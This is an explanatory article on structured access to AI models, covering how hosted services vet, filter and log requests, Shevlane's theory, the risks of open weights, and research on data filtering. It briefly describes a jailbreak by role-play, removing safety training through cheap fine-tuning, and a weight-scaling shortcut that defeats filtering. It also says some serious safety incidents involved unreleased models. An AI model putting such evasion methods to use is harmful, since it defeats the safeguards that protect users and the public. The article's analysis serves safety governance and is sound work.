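# Structured access: governing AI by controlling how people use a model instead of handing it over

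## How a hosted AI model reaches its users

A hosted AI model runs on computers that belong to its developer or to a cloud company, and people use it over the internet. Someone who uses OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude sends text to a data centre and gets text back. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, which stays in the data centre. Hosting is the usual basis for structured access, the practice of letting people use a model under rules while withholding that file. A developer can also publish the file, so that anyone can download it and run the model without the developer's involvement. Both arrangements are common in late 2026.

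### The file and the service

Those numbers are the model's weights. An AI model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, software feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights a little each time. When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison.

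The file can still be enormous. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the trained numbers, nearly all of them weights), according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, more than most home computers can store.

A file of model weights can draft an essay or sort a pile of complaints only when software runs it on suitable chips. Shevlane (2022) bases the argument of *Structured Access* on the fact that a model is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without seeing how it is made. A developer can therefore hand over the information, or keep it and let people use the tool only in certain ways.

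Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 17 July. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. On 27 July Moonshot published the model's weights. Any organisation with enough hardware could then alter the model or run it for its own customers, so Moonshot's computing capacity and decisions about accounts no longer limited who could use it.

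People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to shift its weights towards a particular task or style. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand discharge letters so that the model's drafts follow the hospital's format. Anyone who has the weights can do this freely, but customers of a hosted model can do it only if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service.

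### The path of one request

Suppose someone uses a housekeeping app on a phone to ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question is ordinary and the answer is useful, but the answer includes combinations that give off toxic gas.

The app where a user types a question belongs to an operator, a business that builds a product on a developer's model and serves its own customers. The operator usually knows more about the user than anyone else involved does, including their account, their payment details and perhaps a year of earlier questions. It can decline to forward the question or close the account. Normally it adds instructions, such as keeping answers to household matters, and sends them with the question through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one company's software sends requests to a model on another company's computers. A secret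 key sent with the request identifies the operator but not the user. The developer and the operator are the same company only when people use the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that operators narrow that gap by attaching a stable code for each end user, scrambled so that it reveals no name or email address. Operators have a reason to comply, since OpenAI can then block one misbehaving user without cutting off the rest of the business. If an operator sends no codes and its traffic shows suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI may suspend access for the whole organisation. Only the operator is in a position to stop a blocked user from opening a second account, which would come with a new code and restore the user's access within minutes.

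Operators often reach a model through a cloud company, and who can read a request depends on which company handles it. Anthropic sells the same models by several routes. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data on its own API, on Microsoft's Foundry and on some of the services it runs with Amazon and Google. On Amazon Bedrock and the version that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs Bedrock's models inside accounts that the models' developers cannot enter. If the housekeeping app buys its access through Bedrock, the question about cleaning products passes through AWS's systems and Anthropic never receives it.

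AWS can stop the request too. Customers who want to use Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, must first agree to a setting that lets AWS keep their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and have its own staff review them. Without that setting, the request returns an error, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Customers who break the terms, or ignore questions about a suspected breach, can lose access to a model or to all of Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

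Some operators also add a gateway that passes each request to whichever of several models suits it. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) examined eleven gateways and cloud platforms and found at least six that can record which caller requested which model, and when, without storing any of the content.

The input checks come next and rely on classifiers. A classifier is an automated system, usually much smaller than the model it protects, that sorts text into categories such as harmless and potentially harmful. An email spam filter is one example. OpenAI uses classifiers to grade requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high grades gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. A single question about bleach would probably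 not lead to an error, a warning or a loss of access.

The model then computes a reply, piece by piece, from the text it is given. The only information it receives about the user is what the operator has included. As another safeguard, developers also train their models to refuse some requests. That training is part of the weights, whereas the classifiers are separate software that runs alongside the model.

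People try to get round both. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model gives an answer its safeguards should have blocked. If a chatbot refuses to forge a sick note for a pupil, for example, the pupil might ask instead for a play scene in which a parent reads one aloud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers had made progress against such attacks but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. This is one reason to check the model's answer as well as the question.

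The output checks can catch a harmful reply to a request that looked innocent. OpenAI sometimes holds back an answer while it runs extra checks, which looks to the user like a slow response. If the answer fails, the user sees none of it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule, and that a legitimate request may still go unanswered.

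Providers can also use logs to look for misuse after the model has replied. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, replies and classifier results from its API for up to 30 days. Anthropic normally keeps no conversation content from its API, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that this is because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, a single question about cleaning products would not concern a reviewer, but two hundred questions under one key about quantities, enclosed spaces and ventilation might, even though each could pass the checks on its own. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years.

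Logging is also the step that customers most often have reason to refuse, since hospitals and law firms may have duties of confidentiality. OpenAI and Anthropic both let approved customers choose zero data retention, which means that, with some exceptions, the developer doesn't store prompts or replies after it has answered. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to that traffic, but the developer can't go back and read earlier requests. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

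The reply finally returns through the cloud company and the operator, either of which could still withhold it. Once it reaches the user's screen, the developer has no technical control over the text, and enough replies can be used to train another model. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. For example, a small company could give a leading model thousands of school mathematics problems and train its own cheap tutor on the worked answers. The tutor would gain some of the leading model's ability, even though the leading model's weights never left the data centre.

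### After a download

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A traveller can install a small one on a laptop at home and use it on a plane without an internet connection.

If the traveller asks the question about cleaning products on a private computer running its own copy of the model, the question never leaves the machine. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the company that develops a model from the deployer that serves it, the person who queries it and anyone who fine-tunes it. Here one person can fill every role except developer. The developer has no account to close or key to cancel, and no classifier or log covers the question unless the traveller sets one up. The developer does not learn that the question was asked, and its last chance to stop it was before it published the model file.

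Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) value openness highly in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself. They nonetheless accept that ordinary risk management assumes a developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and that publishing the weights removes those powers. The refusals trained into a model remain after download, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, and even well-meant fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes weakens them. One person who removes a model's refusals can pass the altered copy to thousands of others. The host of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once, while a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it.

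Malicious users still face some obstacles. Sites such as Hugging Face, from which most people would download the file, can take it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier for casual malicious users, though it doesn't affect copies already made. The largest open-weight models also need a great deal of computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from malicious modification of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

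People without such resources can use an open-weight model through a company that hosts it, and that company can choose to restore some of the stops along the path. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps the traffic that classifiers flag for up to 30 days, but it exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published. AWS gives no reason, but a log of suspicious requests is less useful when the customer can run the same model elsewhere unobserved.

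### Hosted and open-weight developers in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the developers that keep their best models' weights private, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), an April survey by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the top four models in the same firm's index on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. Most of the prominent open-weight developers are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash share the lead in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open-Weight Models*, followed by Z.AI and the American company Thinking Machines. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world. Alibaba publishes the widely used Qwen family. Some companies both host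 models and release weights. Moonshot sells subscriptions to a model that it also gives away, and OpenAI has released the two gpt-oss models while keeping its strongest ones on hosted services.

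## What structured access means and where the idea came from

By 2018 companies were already selling image recognition and sentiment analysis (software that judges the feeling a text expresses) as online services, without giving customers the code. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the same arrangement for safety, under the name central access licensing. Users would access AI capabilities hosted in secure data centres, on terms that prohibited malicious use, and the provider could limit how fast they used them. A fraudster who sends personalised phishing emails needs to send a great many, so a speed limit or a small charge could make the fraud unprofitable. The proposal took up about two pages of an appendix, and much of it consisted of questions, including whether a provider could recognise malicious use, whether someone could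 rebuild the model from its answers, and whether people without access could develop the technology on their own.

### From GPT-2 to a published theory

OpenAI faced a practical version of the problem a year later. It had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any passage a user gave it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news, impersonation and spam among the likely abuses. In February 2019 the company published only a much smaller version and withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. Some researchers thought this was a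 smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model nine months after the first announcement, an approach it called staged release. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University went further and, in *OpenGPT-2*, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy while OpenAI was still withholding the original. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

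OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3, a far more capable successor, in June 2020 and kept the model on its own servers instead of publishing the weights in stages. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for its research, few organisations could have run such large models, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Because it couldn't predict every use of the models, OpenAI argued, it was safer to start with limited access and broaden it than to release a model it could never take back.

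Discussion in the wider field still centred on publication. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, was working on publication norms, or shared expectations about how to publish AI research that people might misuse. OpenAI had begun collaborating with it on these norms in 2019. The Partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. For example, it recommended that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work in their papers, and that conferences set up a separate review for risky submissions. It listed common rules for deploying products as further work. Yet OpenAI had already published a paper on GPT-3, and the decisions that did most to limit misuse of the model were about the product.

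Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out a theory for decisions of that kind in a January 2022 paper. Shevlane first called the idea "structured capability access", then shortened the name to "structured access" in a revision that April. Shevlane wanted developers to ask how to structure access to a technology, and to treat the choice of what information to publish as one part of that question. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's shorter summary, links the idea to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that still controls access can narrow or withdraw it when the effects become clear.

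### The two parts of the definition

Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The interaction is meant to prevent the user from using the system harmfully, whether intentionally or not, and from getting around the restrictions on use by modifying or reproducing the system. Since no safeguard stops every misuse, the definition is most useful as a description of what an arrangement is built to do, rather than how well it works.

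Use controls serve the first purpose. They govern who may use the system, for what, and which of its capabilities are available. Shevlane divides them into software-level controls, which are part of the AI system itself, and procedural controls, which are part of the process by which people get access to it. Suppose a developer doesn't want anyone to use its language model for medical diagnosis. It could use a software-level control and remove medical text from the training data, but the model would also become worse at translating a hospital leaflet or helping a nursing student revise. Or it could keep the medical text and use a procedural control, asking customers about their plans and turning away those who want to diagnose patients. This keeps the other uses available, but it depends on customers telling the truth or the developer noticing when they don't.

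Modification and reproduction controls serve the second purpose, and the same example shows why use controls fail without them. If the developer filters out the medical text and then publishes the weights, a customer can fine-tune the model on medical textbooks and restore much of what was left out. If the developer also publishes its data and training code, someone with enough computing power can repeat the training with the medical text included. They could also edit the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training, so that it no longer penalises unsafe behaviour. Vetting is even easier to get around, because an approved clinic that has a copy of the model can pass it to a company that never applied.

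A developer can reduce these risks by withholding the weights and the training code, protecting its servers against theft, and limiting how many questions each customer may ask, which slows distillation. It can still allow some changes by fine-tuning the model for a customer after checking what the customer wants. But it can't hide everything about the model. Shevlane compares the user of a hosted model to an alien who drives a car without seeing the blueprints and still learns something about how cars work. Anyone who tried GPT-3 learned that such a model was possible, and could work out that it continued a passage rather than filling gaps in one.

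Protecting the weights is not enough either. If a developer hosted a model and let anyone use it for any purpose, customers could still use it to do harm, even though they couldn't alter it.

### Local copies and cloud services

Shevlane thinks structured access is possible both for software on users' own machines and for models in the cloud, but strongly prefers the cloud. A developer that hands out local copies can still choose who receives them, build limits into the model, and require a licence key that expires. But it can't directly monitor how the copies are used.

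When a model runs in the cloud, its developer can set different rules for different uses and customers, watch for breaches, block those responsible and change the rules later. The developer can also use the apps that operators build to limit what the model does. One of Shevlane's examples is a chatbot, built on GPT-3, that answers only mathematics questions. The operator's software adds each user's question to the end of a short script in which the chatbot answers two mathematics questions and then politely declines one about a presidential election. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it will probably decline to discuss politics with the user too. OpenAI receives the whole script, so it could notice if the operator quietly removed the refusal and turned the app into a general chatbot. This limit can be set and checked without retraining the model, but it depends on GPT-3 generalising correctly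 from three examples, which Shevlane presents as a hope.

Some products can't depend on the cloud. A self-driving car has to keep working when it loses its internet connection, so its maker must put the model in the car and protect it there.

### Hard cases

Shevlane classes OpenAI's release of GPT-2's smaller models, which was meant to limit misuse, as selective disclosure rather than structured access. Selective disclosure means publishing some information about a system and holding back the rest. Limiting model size was a crude way to control use, because the smaller versions wrote less convincing fake news only by being worse at writing in general. By the last stage it was hardly a control at all. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version that was already public. OpenAI also had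 no way to prevent people from modifying the models. According to its account of the final release, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 models to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Withholding the largest model had not prevented reproduction either, as the copy from Brown showed.

The GPT-3 API of 2020 meets both conditions. OpenAI admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application before it went live, asking who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Customers never received the weights, but distillation remained possible because they received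 the model's answers. OpenAI's terms now restrict using its models' outputs to train substitutes, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) clarified this restriction. The terms give the company grounds to act against a customer who breaks them, but they don't physically prevent distillation.

OpenAI later made the API much easier to join. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list but continued to review applications before launch. A year later it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations by automated and manual means, according to the change log in its *Usage policies*. In a notice quoted by a user in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company predicted that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and delay developers less. The API was still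 structured access, because the definition does not require a check before launch. There was also some reason to rely less on advance review, since a reviewer can look only for dangers that people have already thought of. Looking back on two years of the API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

Google launched a narrower service in October 2019, before the GPT-3 API existed. Its celebrity recognition feature compared faces in pictures and video with a gallery of several thousand actors and athletes. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, explain that customers could not add anyone to the gallery, even for private use. Otherwise, a customer might have turned a tool for labelling films into a surveillance tool by uploading photographs of a former partner or of people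 at a protest. Google also checked by hand that each customer was an established media or entertainment company, or a partner, with an approved use. Some limits came from a human rights assessment by the non-profit organisation BSR, which recommended a narrow definition of "celebrity" and special contract terms on what footage customers could analyse.

Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition* met both conditions more strictly than GPT-3 did, because it performed one task on a fixed list of people. Celebrities could ask Google to remove them from the list, and the public could report misuse through a form. Google Cloud shut the feature down in September 2025.

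DeepMind's work on COVID-19 is harder to classify. In March 2020 the company used AlphaFold to predict the structures of six little-studied proteins from the virus. It released the predictions under an open licence in *Computational predictions of protein structures associated with COVID-19* (2020), but kept AlphaFold itself, which was still in development, in-house. Shevlane cites this to show that a developer can keep a model on its own hardware without building a cloud service for it. Biologists could neither alter AlphaFold nor run it, so the protection against modification was about as strong as it could be. DeepMind also had complete control over the model's use, because it alone chose the proteins. But the open licence let anyone use the predictions, and DeepMind had no way to supervise what they did with them. The case therefore meets the conditions only if "use" means running the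 model. Even then, there was very little interaction to control, because biologists could not submit other proteins.

Encrypted and tamper-resistant models are an attempt to meet both conditions on hardware that belongs to the user. Shevlane describes three techniques:

- In "DeepObfuscation", the developer trains a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and distributes that. The copy conceals the original's structure and responds less well to fine-tuning.
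- "MimosaNet" adds extra weights that make no difference to the model's performance until someone alters them, at which point performance changes dramatically.
- With encrypted weights, the model works well only for someone who supplies a secret key, which the developer can store in a protected chip. Encryption also makes the weights resistant to fine-tuning.

All three mainly control modification and reproduction. They can protect limits that the developer has trained into the model, but they do little by themselves to control use. A key determines who can run the model, but a person with a valid key can ask it anything without the developer's knowledge. An attacker may also break the protection, since they have the file and can work on it for as long as necessary. Shevlane calls structured access on local machines an uphill struggle. These models can meet both conditions in principle, though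 less securely than a hosted one.

Better hardware might help. Brundage and colleagues imagined a chip that would not let anyone copy a model off it without first deleting the original, which would fix the total number of copies. They noted that secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones and that, as far as they knew in 2018, nobody had developed one specifically for AI.

### What the paper left undeveloped

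Many university laboratories lack the money and staff to host a model, so they may have to choose between publishing its weights and letting nobody else use it. Shevlane suggests a shared hub, a "GitHub for structured access", named after the website where programmers publish code. The hub would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide which capabilities each user should get. The paper covers this idea in only a few sentences and does not work out who would pay for the hub, or what would happen if a developer disagreed with the experts about its own model.

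Shevlane also discusses privacy only briefly. He asks how developers could monitor users while respecting their privacy, and refers readers to research on privacy-preserving methods without designing a system. Zero data retention, which OpenAI and Anthropic now offer, protects confidentiality only by giving up the logs that developers could use to monitor users.

In 2022 OpenAI decided for itself which applications of GPT-3 to permit. Partly to address the worry that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, Shevlane proposes that governments could set standards for which capabilities developers offer and to whom, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Governments could also require developers to give outside researchers some minimum level of access. Shevlane does not say which capabilities such a law should cover or how a regulator would check that developers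 complied.

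## How structured access differs from secrecy and from open release

A developer that publishes a powerful model lets anyone use it for anything. A developer that withholds the model completely gives up its benefits and stops outside researchers from studying its dangers. Shevlane proposed structured access as a way to avoid both costs. The case for it depends on five premises:

1. Some AI capabilities are dual-use, which means that they serve both beneficial and harmful ends.
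2. No partial disclosure of a model enables only the good uses.
3. A hosted service can separate good uses from bad ones.
4. The developer can protect the service from copying and bypass.
5. No equal substitute is freely available.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons for a developer not to publish a model, or part of it. Premises 3 to 5 are reasons why hosting would work better, and they depend on how well filters and vetting perform, how hard it is to copy a model from its answers, and what an attacker could download instead.

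### Dual-use capabilities

A model built for good purposes can also be used for harm. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the language models that correct grammar and translate can also write spam and phishing emails. A model that predicts how a mutation changes a viral protein could help a vaccine developer prepare for new variants, or help someone else design a more dangerous virus. Shevlane adds that a model built only for good purposes can become harmful when someone modifies it. For example, a debt collector could fine-tune a model that writes polite payment reminders so that it writes threats.

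But premise 1 covers only some capabilities. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would publish the weights of small teaching models because even their worst misuse does limited damage. They warn against using worries about the most powerful systems to justify restricting access to the rest. People also disagree about which uses are harmful. Solaiman gives the example of sexual content, which some cultures accept and some laws restrict. A developer that hosts a model has to decide such questions for its users.

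### Information and tools

Premise 2 depends on Shevlane's distinction between a model as information and a model as a tool. Shevlane compares lending people the tool to giving them a keycard to certain rooms of a building.

Partial disclosure often works well for facts, as when an employee proves they are fit for work without revealing their medical history. It works badly for technical knowledge, because the same instructions serve many purposes. Shevlane argues there is "no sweet spot" at which a person knows enough to achieve only the beneficial ends, since anyone who knows enough to use the technology at all can use it as they like.

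Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot based on the design of GPT-2. Microsoft researchers trained it on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019, *DialoGPT*). They removed replies that contained words on a blocklist and excluded many forums likely to be offensive. The chatbot still sometimes produced toxic replies, so they published the model without the code that generates text from it. A language model outputs only probabilities for the next word, and the missing code was needed to choose a word, add it to the text and repeat.

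Without this code, users got no replies at all. But they could find substitute code online, and the paper named the method, which picks at random from the most likely words. Substitute code gave them the offensive replies along with the polite ones. Shevlane accepts that people who took this trouble might be more responsible than average, but considers withholding the code an imprecise and insecure way to control use.

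Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration of the chatbot with toxicity controls. The demonstration was close to structured access because the researchers could choose who took part and filter the replies, but its controls did not affect people who downloaded the model.

Shevlane's argument is easy to make about DialoGPT because the withheld code was simple to replace and had no particular connection with offensive language. A developer might do better by withholding something needed only for harmful uses.

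Even then, it could not take back what it had published if, for instance, someone later invented a technology that made the model more useful to criminals. Recipients can also pass the information on. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman. Restricting downloads to approved people creates a barrier, but Solaiman considers it unreliable because researchers share files.

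Altered copies add to the problem because safety tests on the original model reveal little about them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing power.

### Knowing and doing

Structured access is related to structured transparency, an approach to sharing sensitive information set out in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020). A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules about who can know what and when, and what they can do with the knowledge. The standard example is a sniffer dog, which shows whether a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else inside it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) traces the idea to the theory that people care more about whether information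 flows appropriately for the setting than about restricting it.

Shevlane distinguishes structured transparency, which governs what people know about an AI system, from structured access, which governs what they can do with it. An auditor might learn that a bank's model rejects more applicants from one district without being able to use the model to approve a loan. A customer of a hosted language model might use it to draft a thousand letters and learn almost nothing about how it works.

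Structured access overlaps with structured transparency, whose definition also covers what people do with their knowledge. But limits on how people use knowledge are hard to enforce once they have it, whereas the host of a model can check every request.

Secrecy and openness can work together. A developer must hide whatever would help someone copy its model, but it can still reveal a good deal about the model's behaviour and safety.

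### When the answer is dangerous

A developer can keep a hosted language model's design private, but users keep the information in its answers. If the model explains how to break into a hospital's network, a user can save the explanation and share it, even after the developer closes the user's account. The developer then has no more control over the explanation than it would have over published weights.

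Hosting a model gives the developer finer control than publishing its weights. Publishing the weights makes every answer the model can give available to everyone, whereas a host can decide separately whether to allow each answer. For example, the host can let the model explain which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but not how to make a nerve agent.

But some individual answers are dual-use. A precise description of a software flaw helps both a programmer fixing it and an intruder exploiting it, and leaving out details makes it less useful to both. In such cases the developer can only choose who receives the answer. Premise 2 therefore applies to some answers as well as to models, and hosting the model helps in these cases only if the developer can tell the programmer from the intruder.

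### Filtering the training data

Developers could also try to stop a model from learning dangerous material, then publish its weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They asked the models questions about dual-use biology, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. When the test did not show all the possible answers together, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

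The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights), more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information if a prompt included a passage containing it. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Consistent with this, DialoGPT produced toxic replies even though its training data had been filtered.

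Ten thousand steps offers little protection in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and they expect the scarcity of good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Later experiments suggest that this obstacle varies by field. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely intact. The effect grew with the size of the model. But the researchers already had the missing sequences from a protein database, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance.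 Even for the largest model, the computing cost about $80. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found a shortcut. They multiplied one set of weights in the filtered model by eight and divided a matching set by eight. The two changes cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same, but it learns faster during fine-tuning. After 293 steps it scored 69.3% on the questions used for training, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On new questions it scored 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered model and 45% for the filtered model without the shortcut. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to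 tampering. Three short runs per model are weak evidence for so broad a claim, but the shortcut takes an attacker almost no effort.

Developers can also strengthen filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical text and, during training, regularly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting that text. Undoing this in a model with about a billion parameters took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing filtering alone, but that was still only about 2 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train the model.

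Tse and colleagues still rank filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models. Filtering challenges premise 2 because a developer can publish a filtered model that keeps most of its good uses and makes some bad ones harder. But filtering does not separate the good and bad uses of the same knowledge, so a vaccine laboratory that downloads the model loses the same virology as an attacker. Rathi and Radford (2026), who developed a more precise filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, call the method "a blunt instrument" because it removes text about a subject whether or not that text contributes to a dangerous ability.

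Premise 2 therefore holds if "only the good uses" is taken literally. But hosted services also let some harmful uses through, so the fairer test is whether hosting separates good uses from bad ones better than filtering does. That depends on premises 3 and 4.

Developers can also combine the two methods. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host of a filtered model could connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user needs that knowledge. The vaccine laboratory could then use the virology that filtering had removed from the model.

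### The release gradient

Solaiman arranges the ways of releasing an AI system along a gradient with six levels, which includes options besides secrecy, hosting and open release. The last column of the table applies Shevlane's definition to each level.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Structured access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, and perhaps no knowledge that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher | No, secrecy |
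| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 | Not in GPT-2's case |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Yes, if the developer limits use |
| Cloud or API | A channel for software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 | Yes, if the developer limits use |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B | Rarely, because users can alter their copies |
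| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | BLOOM | No, open release |

Solaiman considers the API level of the gradient favourable for structured access. Structured access is not a level on the gradient, because the levels mostly describe what outsiders receive, while structured access also depends on the rules they have to follow.

Those rules can be legal as well as technical, which makes some systems hard to classify. Solaiman classes the language model BLOOM as fully open, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one step below that because its licence restricts use. The licence gives BLOOM's developers a legal claim against people who break its terms, but it does not stop those people from running the model.

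A model's place on the gradient is also a poor guide to how many people can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability from access in *Beyond Release*. A model is available if its developer has released it. Access is people's ability to use it, which depends on their money, equipment and technical skill, and on how well the model suits their needs, including whether it handles their language.

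In early 2025 anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally required at least $200,000 of specialised chips. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's weights, yet customers could use the model through its API for $10 per million input tokens. A small charity that wanted help with grant applications could therefore get more use out of the closed model.

Easy access also helps malicious users. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a well-designed chat interface lets people with little technical skill produce harmful material. Hosting a model can let more of these people use it than publishing its weights would, so hosting it without use controls could be more dangerous.

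### Models and findings withheld in 2026

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at the two companies have debated whether to stop releasing their most powerful models and use them only internally. An internal model, like a hosted one, runs on computers that the developer controls, but nobody outside the company can send it requests. Structured access requires an interaction between the system and its user, so for the public, keeping a model internal is secrecy, even if the company announces that the model exists.

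Publishing some of the model's work does not change that. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can study the proof, but they can't give the model a problem of their own. If Anthropic let them do so under limits, it would be offering structured access. Mills reports some support for a similar compromise, in which companies would keep their strongest models and sell products based on them for fields such as science and mathematics.

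Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some of the industry's serious safety incidents involved unreleased models. Structured access has the same limitation, because controls on outside users do not stop a model from causing harm while its developer is running it.

The second case concerns findings rather than a model. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. This too is secrecy. The companies could not let people use a method of attack without revealing how it works, whereas people can use a model without seeing its weights.

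They did disclose one useful fact, that the newer post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. A bank can act on this by changing its encryption, without learning how to attack the old kind. This kind of partial disclosure works for facts, and it resembles structured transparency because the government and the public learned different things.

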